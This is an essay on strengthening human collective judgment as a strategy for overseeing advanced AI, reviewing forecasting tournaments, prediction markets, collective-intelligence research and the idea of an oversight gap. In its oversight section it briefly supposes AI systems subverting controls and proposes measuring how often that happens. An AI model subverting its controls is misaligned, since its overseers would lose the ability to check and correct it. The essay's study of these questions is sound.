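# Strengthening human collective judgment as a strategy against advanced AI risk

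## The proposal and the argument behind it

Strengthening human collective judgment is one strategy for lowering the risk from advanced AI. Its advocates want to make groups of people, and the institutions they run, better at reasoning, forecasting and deciding, so that people stay competent to oversee AI systems as the systems improve. The strategy focuses on the people who decide what to build, what to release and when to stop, whereas much other work on AI risk focuses on the AI systems themselves, by trying to train them towards safe goals or writing software that catches misbehaviour.

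The proposal grew out of research by psychologists, economists and biologists on how groups pool what their members know, and out of a debate among philosophers and policy researchers about the order in which technologies arrive.

### Collective judgment, and how to score it

Collective judgment means the beliefs and decisions that a group or institution reaches by combining what its members know. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model. A biologist on the staff has read the test results on pathogens and thinks the model would help an amateur a little. A security engineer knows how quickly outsiders stripped the safeguards from the company's previous model. A lawyer knows which conditions the agency can enforce, and an economist has an idea of how much a six-month delay would hurt the hospitals that want to use the model. None of them knows all of this,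 so the agency has to combine what they know into a belief (say, a 5 percent chance that release leads to serious harm within a year) and then decide whether to release the model, release it with conditions, or hold it back.

This can go wrong in several ways. The engineer may defer to senior staff who speak first. Everyone may have relied on the same test report from the company, in which case four opinions are worth little more than one. Or the group may reach a sound belief but act on it late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a real example of delay from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The decision could have come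 sooner without cleverer committee members.

To test whether a method improves a group's beliefs, researchers need questions whose answers will become known and a way to score the forecasts. They usually use the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better.

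Suppose the regulator's staff put an 80 percent chance on outsiders breaking the new model's safeguards within a month, and a 30 percent chance on a rival company releasing a similar model by summer. If outsiders do break the safeguards in that month but the rival releases nothing, the first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Answering 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for knowing nothing, while complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

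The score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The second term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. On a question that really is a coin toss, even the best-informed forecaster can expect no better than 0.25. Two groups' scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions, or questions of about the same difficulty.

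Brier scores from different studies aren't always directly comparable. Most newer studies use a scale from 0 to 1, but some older ones follow Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles every score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2, the staff's 0.065 becomes 0.13, and constant guessing at 50 percent scores 0.5. A score of 0.25 is respectable on this scale, but it is what constant guessing at 50 percent scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

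Brier scores measure only the accuracy of beliefs about questions that resolve. The regulator's most important question may never resolve, because if the agency holds the model back, nobody observes what its release would have done.

### What "differential" asks for

The second root is differential technological development, a term that Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because some country or company will probably develop any technology that is commercially attractive and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. For the worst technologies, a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, above all those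 that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. He considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) emphasize the relative timing of technologies. Their model is low-emission energy, which limits climate damage if it arrives soon enough to replace dirtier technologies. They say the approach is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. They find only that both are sometimes possible.

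A differential strategy speeds up protective abilities relative to dangerous ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down technology as a whole. A useful project therefore fits the strategy only if it helps protection more than it helps the danger. Suppose AI systems will be able to carry out a type of cyberattack in 24 months, and tools to detect it will be ready in 30. Funding that brings both forward by eight months still leaves six months of exposure, while funding that brings only the detection tools forward by eight months has them ready two months before the attack is possible.

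Better group judgment has been a candidate for differential technological development from the start. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended intelligence augmentation and information technology because they can make people "smarter individually and collectively". In the same passage he also recommended surveillance, and superintelligence on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser would help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how far such labels just reflect people's current worries. Nielsen's other examples are also hard to classify. A missile shield, for instance, looks defensive but makes a first strike safer for the country that owns it. Nielsen keeps the concept but advises having independent people regularly re-evaluate whether a given line of work really is differential.

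A method that improves collective judgment may help a regulator foresee which AI model will be dangerous, but it may also help a company foresee which research bet will pay off. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) tries to draw a line between understanding the world, as in forecasting, policy and strategy, and building new technology, as in coding, AI research and robotics. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very rapid AI progress; "epistemics" means the ways people work out what is true.) Building usually comes with quick feedback from experiments and with precise mathematical models, while understanding depends more on messy evidence from many fields and on correcting for political bias. If the two call for different methods, people can perhaps advance one ahead of the other. The essay tentatively suggests that this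 would be good, and grants exceptions to each of these contrasts.

Bostrom's formula called for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones. Forethought's researchers mostly pursue the second, and their *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) explains why. Anyone can build a helpful tool without permission, whereas delaying a breakthrough requires agreement from everyone who might make it, and also creates opponents. This reasoning seems right as far as it goes, but the strategy on its own doesn't slow dangerous technologies, so it depends on developing beneficial ones faster.

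### Oversight and the oversight gap

People are supposed to use their better judgment to oversee AI. Oversight here means understanding what an AI system or AI project is doing well enough to approve, correct or stop it, and having the power to do so. This definition adapts one from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which studies only the research that produces new AI systems and what happens as AI takes over more of it. Its definition also requires both understanding and informed control. An academic who understands a training run but cannot halt it therefore lacks oversight of it, as does a minister who has the power to halt it but cannot tell when to use that power.

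Chan and colleagues distinguish how much oversight an activity needs (oversight demand), how much the people in charge can provide (oversight capacity), and how much they actually provide. The oversight gap is demand minus what they actually provide. Suppose AI agents at a company make 1,000 changes a week that deserve a human check. The staff have the time and skill to check 600, but a deadline is near, so they check only 400. The gap is 1,000 minus 400, or 600. If a better method raises capacity to 800 but the staff still check only 400 because of the deadline, the gap stays at 600. Chan and colleagues make the same point without numbers when they say that cost or negligence can leave capacity unused.

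Real oversight is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how much oversight is needed, because people disagree about how much money or research speed to give up for safety. They ask only what would raise or lower the demand. Automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, all of which somebody should review. If progress speeds up, each decision to train the next model may carry higher stakes. Human researchers may also lose the close knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors, or face results in mathematics new to them. On the other hand, automation could free researchers to spend more time on checking. AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and people can monitor them more continuously than human colleagues would tolerate. More capable systems might also make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues do not predict which effects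 will be larger. They propose that companies and outside groups start measuring them, for instance by recording how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert controls.

Better collective judgment mainly increases capacity, mostly by improving understanding. It can also help a group choose which 400 of the 1,000 changes to check, and choosing well may matter as much as checking more. It does little to reduce demand unless people use it to decide to build less, or more slowly.

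### Who has proposed it

The proposals fall into two families, and the evidence for each is different. People-only methods improve group judgment without AI, through training, well-chosen teams, averaging of independent estimates, prediction markets and structured discussion. In AI-assisted methods, AI systems gather evidence, forecast, summarise or argue, while people make or approve the judgment. For example, the regulator uses a people-only method if it averages separate probabilities from ten specialists. If an AI system first reads 4,000 pages of test logs and drafts the case for and against release, the method is AI-assisted, even though the same ten people vote at the end.

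Yang and Sandberg (2023) make the broadest people-only case in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*. Vicky Chuqiao Yang studies group behaviour at MIT, and Anders Sandberg was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They observe that the outcomes of nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous AI all depend on whether governments, scientific communities and other groups work well, so they suggest treating group competence as infrastructure. They compare this to giving a tightrope walker a balancing pole, which helps against every gust of wind, instead of trying to predict each gust.

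Yang and Sandberg also think researchers who study catastrophes have relied too heavily on game theory. Its models usually have a few players and fixed rules, and focus on how cooperation fails. Yang and Sandberg would rather ask how a group can process scattered information so well that it outperforms its members. They think such groups could help with prediction, through markets, forecasting tournaments and pooled expert opinion, and with adaptation once a crisis has begun. One example is a contest to find ten weather balloons placed across the United States. The winning team found them all within nine hours by rewarding people for recruiting other searchers as well as for finding balloons.

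Yang and Sandberg read the research as showing that groups do best when members think differently from one another, pick up social cues, and have roughly equal influence. Many companies instead reward individual output, and a few accounts can dominate a social network. Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that the research doesn't specify how to create a good group, and that most of the studies concern routine work such as brainstorming or medical diagnosis, so researchers still need to test whether the same factors help in urgent, high-stakes situations.

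Two parts of their case look weaker when the risk in question is AI. First, they hope that the right way of combining views can turn conflicting interests into a strength, and point to schools of fish, where each fish prefers a slightly different direction and the school as a whole senses more than any fish does. That example shows a group pooling information, but not how to settle a dispute between a company that wants to release a model and a regulator that wants to stop it. Second, in the comparison with the walker, a longer pole does not make the wind stronger, but AI keeps improving, and better human judgment might contribute to that.

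MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do so much of the world's research that a century of technological progress fits into a decade or less. Human thinking and institutional schedules would not speed up to match. To convey the effect, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that improving decision-making in general is unusually valuable under such pressure because it helps with many problems at once, including ones nobody has foreseen. Their proposals draw on both families and include AI forecasters that beat human ones, AI policy advisers, permission for civil servants to use the best models, higher salaries for government experts, and less rigid hiring.

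MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that people could wait, make superintelligent AI safe, and then let it advise everyone. They accept this for some problems but argue that others will arise before such an adviser exists. New institutions or treaties can also take years to negotiate, even with excellent advice. Officials may distrust good advice from a machine, or never get clearance to ask for it.

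Forethought has developed the AI-assisted version most fully. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) calls for faster development of AI applications for forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation and treaty verification, so that they are ready before the dangers they address. Forethought argues that even a few months' gain could be enough, and that around 30 percent of the people who work on existential risk should focus on such applications now. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes possible tools, including software that traces where a claim came from, on-demand forecasts and confidential monitoring of agreements, but does not measure their effects. Part of the motivation is the belief that most of the danger from AI comes from avoidable mistakes.

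These advocates are not independent of one another. Sandberg co-wrote both the paper with Yang and the one with Sandbrink, and the *Design sketches* thank MacAskill and Moorhouse for their input. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the proposal than the number of papers might suggest, and the proposal has to be judged on the argument for it.

### The argument in six premises

The strategy depends on all of the following claims being at least partly true, though none of its advocates sets out the argument in quite this form.

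1. **Groups can become much more accurate than they are now.** If this is false, the strategy has nothing to offer and the other premises do not matter.
2. **The gains hold on hard problems, those with many parts that depend strongly on one another.** If they vanish there, the methods may still sharpen routine forecasts, but they do not reach the judgments on which AI risk turns.
3. **The gains carry over to checking AI systems, including systems that know more than the people who check them.** If this fails, better judgment can still help governments with budgets, treaties and priorities. It can no longer stand in for direct checks on what an AI system is doing.
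4. **The gains last as AI improves.** If they do not, the strategy buys time, and its worth depends on how much time and on what people do with it.
5. **Institutions take up the methods and tools in time.** If they do not, oversight capacity rises while the oversight that people actually provide stays where it was.
6. **The net effect is safer AI development, and not just faster development.** If this is false, the strategy is useful without being differential, and it could shorten the time available for safety work.

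The full argument requires all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. That figure is too low because the premises are linked. A method that copes with hard problems, for example, is also more likely to help in checking AI. The calculation also treats each premise as either true or false, though most are matters of degree. A gain that halves on hard problems is still a gain. If the first or last premise failed, the strategy would fail as a way to reduce AI risk, but if the third or fourth failed, a smaller version would still be viable.

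The premises also apply differently to the two families. A trained panel of forecasters does not have to trust any AI system, but it does not improve when a new model comes out. A forecasting assistant built on that model can improve with it, but the third premise then applies to the assistant's users too, because they have to be able to tell when it is wrong.

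## How far groups can be made more accurate

The argument's first premise is that groups can become much more accurate than they are now. Methods that use only people test this most cleanly, because no AI system's knowledge or mistakes affect the results. The oldest and easiest of these methods is to average separate estimates.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

If ten of the regulator's staff each estimate how many weeks outsiders will need to break a new model's safeguards, some will guess too high and others too low, so averaging their estimates cancels some of the errors. The more often the staff make the same mistake, the less error averaging removes.

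Each estimate equals the truth, plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus a personal error. Over many questions the personal errors average zero, and they have variance σ², which is their average squared size. The error correlation, written ρ (rho), is how far the members of a group tend to make the same mistakes. At 0, knowing one person's error is no help in guessing another's. At 1, everyone errs identically. To find the variance of the average of n estimates, add n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then divide by n². The result is

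σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding people shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first as it was. If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so a group of n people with correlated errors is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. When ρ is above zero, that number never exceeds 1/ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, ten people count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent people. A hundred count as 3.26, and a crowd of any size counts as at most 3.33. Recruiting ninety more staff would therefore help the regulator very little. If it could instead bring ρ down to 0.1, perhaps by giving people different evidence to read, the original ten would count as 5.3.

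Averaging does not reduce the shared bias. The average squared error of the group's estimate is b² plus the variance above, and b² does not depend on n. Suppose the staff overestimate by four weeks on average, because they have all read the same optimistic report from the company, and their personal errors have a standard deviation of six weeks. One person's estimate is then typically off by 7.2 weeks, the average of ten people's estimates by 5.4, and the average of an unlimited crowd's by 5.2. Without the bias, the average of ten would be off by only 3.6.

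A similar result holds for probabilities. The Brier score of an average forecast equals the average of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. If one person says 90 percent, another says 50 percent and the event happens, they score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. Their average forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the two forecasts. So the average forecast never scores worse than the members do on average, but it scores no better when they all agree.

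A group can thus improve without growing if its members become less erratic, less biased, or less likely to make the same mistakes. The largest experiments on these improvements come from a forecasting contest that an American intelligence agency funded.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed. In the first two years, questions stayed open for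 102 days on average.

The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning participants to different kinds of training and ways of working. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which included 199 questions and began with 2,246 participants. All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83 percent were men.

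The probability training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for overconfidence and the habit of seeking only confirming evidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams, where they could share articles and criticise one another's reasons. Everyone still submitted a personal forecast. At the end of the first year, the researchers named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2 percent, "superforecasters" and put them into five elite teams.

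Mellers and colleagues used the older Brier scale, from 0 to 2. In the second year the average individual scores, for questions open at least a month, were:

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
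| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period of the second year, training cut the error of people who worked alone by about 8 percent, and teamwork cut the error of trained people by a further 22 percent. The training effect was small, but it is remarkable that 45 minutes of training still improved accuracy months later. Training made a statistically clear difference in only that period of the second year, though some of the "untrained" people had taken another form of training the year before, which would have hidden part of the effect.

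In this experiment, people in teams beat people who only saw the crowd's forecasts, and both groups beat people who worked alone without them. Many theorists still recommend keeping forecasters apart, because people who read the same articles and hear the same arguments come to make the same mistakes, which should raise ρ in the averaging formula. The experiment's results are individual scores, and better individuals could still make a worse average if their errors became too similar. The project's work on combining forecasts provides evidence on whether this happens.

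Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. The cause is harder to isolate here, because the researchers chose them for their record and then gave them good colleagues and a flattering title. They also worked much harder than ordinary teams, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6, and answering 95 questions compared with 61. Part of their advantage may therefore come from extra effort, which an agency would have to pay for.

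Luck alone does not explain superforecasters' accuracy. Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average the next year, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not in either of two years. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study from the same project covering more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants, also found that skill was consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it.

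Better methods did not help with every surprise. One question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single large miss is therefore weak evidence about a method, but a regulator facing one decision of enormous consequence cannot average out its errors over 199 questions, as the forecasters could.

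### Bias, information and noise

Less bias, better information and less noise would each lower a Brier score, and each has different implications for groups. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used the tournament data to separate the three. They define bias as a systematic tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Information is how closely forecasts follow the evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as when someone reacts to an irrelevant headline or turns the same hunch into 60 percent on Monday and 75 percent on Friday.

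The comparison used yes-or-no questions 30 days before the answer was known, recoded so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. On a scale from 0 to 1, untrained people working alone scored 0.21 and trained ones 0.19 on the same questions. Trained teams scored 0.14, and superforecasters, on a somewhat different set of questions, scored 0.08.

Almost all of the benefit of training came from less noise, which surprised the researchers because they had designed the course to remove biases. Among trained people, working in teams reduced the score by about 8 percent through less noise, 6 percent through less bias and 4 percent through more information. Between untrained individuals and superforecasters, the corresponding figures were 23.5, 15 and 8 percent, which suggests that superforecasters owe more to discipline than to reading the news unusually well. The superforecaster figures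 add up to about 47 percent, somewhat less than the drop in the raw scores, because they come from a fitted model.

This is encouraging for averaging, which removes noise well. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

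But most groups in the tournament also expected too much change. Change happened on roughly 19 percent of the questions. The fitted model implies that untrained individuals gave it an average probability of about 38 percent, partly because of bias and partly because noise pulls probabilities towards 50 percent. Averaging the forecasts of more such people brings the group's forecast closer to 38 percent, not to 19. For superforecasters, the model implies an average of about 21 percent, and change happened on 20 percent of their questions.

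The low rate of change also provides a tougher benchmark than guessing 50 percent. Answering 19 percent to every question would have scored about 0.15, which is better than the untrained and trained individuals and roughly the same as the trained teams. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody knew the exact rate in advance, but it suggests that much of the benefit of training and teamwork was that people stopped doing worse than a simple rule. Superforecasters had roughly half the rule's error.

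In the last ten days or so before a question resolved, superforecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary teams, apparently because they lowered their forecasts for unlikely events to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the prizes led them to play for first place. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent will score slightly better on almost every such question and much worse on the few where the event happens. Honest forecasts give the best Brier score on average, but this gamble can improve the chance of finishing first. An agency that ranks its staff publicly might encourage the same behavior.

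### Markets, polls and weighted averages

A group can combine its members' separate forecasts through a prediction market or a prediction poll. In a market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $100 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of $30 implies a probability of about 30 percent. In a poll, people state probabilities directly and receive a score for each, and a formula combines their answers.

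In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared the results on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But the polls did better when the researchers used forecasts from teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for underconfidence. The polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long-running questions, when a warning would be most useful. According to Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*, team polls combined with a weighting algorithm did best. So teamwork still improved the combined forecast, even if discussion did make people's errors more alike.

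The adjustment for timidity, known as extremising, corrects a flaw in averaging. If two people hold separate pieces of evidence and each piece alone justifies 70 percent, both together justify more. Starting from even odds, they multiply to 49 to 9, or 84 percent, yet the average stays at 70. The project therefore replaced an average p with

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is above 1. With a = 1.5, the value it used for ordinary teams, 70 percent becomes 78 percent. The right amount depends on how much evidence the members share. If all of them rely on one test report, their agreement is no reason to go beyond 70, and extremising would make the group overconfident.

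One season later, the advantage of polls looked smaller. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared four crowds on the 136 questions of the final season. Their markets had an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, so that a trader doesn't have to wait for another trader. In an earlier randomised comparison they had found this design more accurate than a conventional exchange, particularly on questions that attracted few traders. The Brier scores of the combined forecasts, on the 0-to-2 scale, were:

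| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll with weighting | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The difference between markets and polls was small enough to be chance. Elite crowds had 21 percent less error than ordinary crowds, a difference too large to be chance, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times the size. A plain average of the elite forecasters still had 15 percent less error than the fully weighted forecast of the ordinary ones, which implies that weighting improved the elite forecast by about a further 10 percent. Choosing the right people improved accuracy more than greatly enlarging the crowd, much as the formula would predict for a crowd with correlated errors.

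Results from the elite crowds call for caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to markets or polls. Many chose for themselves or stayed with the system they knew. Finding these forecasters also took several seasons of scored questions and thousands of volunteers, and a new AI regulator would have no such record to start from. It could look for talent in either system, since Atanasov and colleagues found that people who had qualified through markets later did as well in polls as those who had qualified through polls.

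An organisation can also use markets and polls together. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs was more accurate than using prices alone. The traders evidently knew things that their trades did not reflect.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters, that they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports by about 30 percent, is broader than the comparison behind it. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* repeats the claim, which has done a lot to persuade people that good methods can replace privileged knowledge.

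In 2013 and 2014, the intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own staff. Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and his colleagues compared it with the Good Judgment Project on 139 shared questions. The project's best forecast had 34.7 percent less error than the market's. But this forecast came from an algorithm that combined the predictions of ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy and other traits, and then moved the result closer to 0 or 100 percent.

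*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), from the research consultancy Arb, argues that the figure partly measures the difference between an algorithm and a thinly traded market. When both sides used a market, the project's forecasters and the analysts did about equally well. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it.

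Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, replied that the 34.7 percent figure reflects the project's best methods. They conceded that nobody has data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. As the closest substitute, they cited results from the following year, when a superforecaster market and the same algorithm were statistically tied. That makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market, but the inference combines results from two years and two sets of questions. The two executives also have a commercial interest in the answer because their company sells superforecasts.

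No experiment has given analysts the same teams, scoring and weighting as the volunteers. Much of the information about the analysts' market remains secret, so it is also unclear whether they were forecasting within their own specialities. A separate attempt to score analysts' written reports relied on readers to translate phrases into probabilities. The readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent skill of the reports depended heavily on who was reading.

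Studies comparing forecasters with other experts have found only small differences. In the best study that Arb found, health professionals and trained forecasters performed about equally, and in an unpublished extension of it, a crowd of forecasters did roughly 3 percent better than a crowd of experts. Arb's researchers thought, with 40 percent confidence, that expertise could matter more in complex fields such as machine learning. For AI oversight, it therefore seems sensible to train and score experts rather than replace them with generalists. The 34.7 percent figure is good evidence that the whole package of methods works, but only weak evidence for any rule about who should forecast.

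### The collective intelligence factor

Forecasting tournaments test only one kind of task. In 2010, Anita Woolley and four co-authors asked whether some groups are better than others at tasks in general. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern they summarise in a single number, the g-factor. Woolley's team looked for the equivalent in groups and called it the collective intelligence factor, or c-factor.

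Harvard Kennedy School's *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 699 people to 192 small groups and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations. One factor explained 43 to 44 percent of the variation in performance across tasks. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) reports that the factor also predicted how groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer checkers and 0.28 for architectural design. Members' average intelligence was only weakly linked to the factor. Groups scored higher when members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, which the researchers explained by women's better results on that eye test.

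If this holds up, a regulator could make a committee smarter by changing how its members talk to each other, without hiring cleverer people. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) gives reasons to doubt it. The paper pooled data from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the c-factor and performance on other tasks, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.40. That accounts for about 7 percent of the differences between groups. More troubling, every replication attempt in which Woolley or her affiliates took part had succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers had failed in part or entirely. Around four in five samples were too small to reliably detect an effect of the expected size.

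In the few samples that allowed a comparison, Rowe and colleagues found that members' average IQ predicted performance on the further tasks even less well than the c-factor did, so their results do not show that individual intelligence fully explains group performance. But earlier and larger reviews had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28, and the tests for individuals and groups differed so much that the comparison put IQ at a disadvantage. Rowe and colleagues advised organisations not to adopt the c-factor until there is better evidence.

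The defenders answered with more data. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again reported a general factor. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a pool of the same size, with 5,279 people, and now prefer a hierarchical model made up of collective memory, attention and reasoning. It fitted best for established groups, which had had time to learn to work together. The larger sample addresses the complaint about statistical power, but the complaint about independence remains because Woolley is an author of both analyses.

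The practical advice has held up less well than the factor itself. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the share of women, but a moderate one with conscientiousness. The eye test may also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish most adults from one another. Even a solid correlation across groups would not prove that a chair can improve decisions by evening out speaking time, because good groups may find it easier to take turns. The Good Judgment Project used random assignment, which gives a much firmer basis for advice.

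### Rosenberg's "collective superintelligence"

The computer scientist Louis Rosenberg makes the most ambitious claim, that networked people could reach superintelligence themselves and that this would be safer than building a superintelligent AI. In a guest article for VentureBeat, he describes splitting a large crowd into overlapping chat groups of about five. An AI agent in each group summarises the discussion and presents its points to a neighbouring group, so that ideas can spread through the crowd. He compares this to a school of fish, in which each fish reacts only to its neighbours.

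In one reported test, 240 people estimated the number of gumballs in a photographed jar that held 659. Individual estimates were off by an average of 361, or 55 percent, while the average of all 240 estimates was off by 163, or 25 percent. After the participants chatted for four minutes in 47 linked groups, their collective answer was off by 82, or 12 percent. ChatGPT 4.0, working alone, was off by 42 percent.

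The gain over the plain average is real for that jar, and the averaging formula suggests why the average could be improved on. If the 240 errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have cut a typical error of 361 to about 25. The average was still off by 163, so the crowd must have shared a large error. Discussion may help people find such an error, which averaging cannot do.

But superintelligence usually means outperforming people across the board, and halving the error on one question about one jar falls far short of that. The plain average is also a weak baseline. A better test would include a weighted average, and the same small groups chatting without AI agents, to show whether linking the groups adds anything. The same people gave both sets of answers, so if they took the survey first, the chat also gave them a second chance to consider the question. Rosenberg has an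 obvious interest in the result because he founded Unanimous AI, which has built its business on this kind of technology. His other prominent example, a correct prediction of the first four horses in the 2016 Kentucky Derby at odds of 540 to 1, is a single bet, and he acknowledges that luck played a part. The method is also itself AI-assisted, since AI agents carry the arguments between groups, and ChatGPT's score in the test came from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

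### The size of the gains

The tournament provides by far the strongest evidence for people-only methods. In its second year, training, teamwork and selection together cut the middle-period score from 0.39 to 0.19, a large improvement. This result applies to educated volunteers answering questions that resolve clearly within months, and it may not hold for problems with many interdependent parts. The ranges below combine second-year, middle-period scores from Mellers and colleagues with 30-day scores from Satopää and colleagues. Both draw on the same tournament, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Each percentage is measured from a different baseline, so the rows can't be added together.

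| Method | Compared with | Reduction in Brier score | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability training, 45 minutes | No training | 8 to 13 percent | Random assignment (Mellers and colleagues; Satopää and colleagues) |
| Working in a team | Working alone | 18 to 26 percent | Random assignment (same two sources) |
| Top 2 percent in elite teams | Trained ordinary teams | 32 to 43 percent | Selected on past record, and more effort per question (same two sources) |
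| Small elite crowd, forecasts combined | Ordinary crowd three times the size | 21 percent | Selected on past record (Atanasov and colleagues) |
| Weighting, recency and extremising | Plain average of the same elite forecasters | About 10 percent | Same forecasts, two calculations (Atanasov and colleagues) |
| Weighted team polls | Markets with an automated market maker | 6 to 10 percent, possibly chance | Random for new ordinary forecasters, not for elite ones (Atanasov and colleagues) |

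## What happens to the gains as problems get harder

Each question in the forecasting tournament called for a single probability, and the outcome was known within months. The second premise requires the gains to hold on harder problems too. But "hard" can mean at least four things, and groups handle some kinds of difficulty better than others.

Researchers call one kind of difficulty task complexity, which is the number of parts in a task and how strongly they depend on each other. The regulator faces it when writing the conditions for releasing a model. If only vetted customers may use the model, the company can loosen its filters, but the vetting takes staff away from testing.

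A problem can also be hard in the sense that few people answer it correctly. The question of Australia's capital has only one part, but many people answer Sydney because what they know about the country leads them to the wrong answer. A railway timetable, by contrast, has thousands of interlocking parts, yet anyone can check whether it puts two trains on the same track at once.

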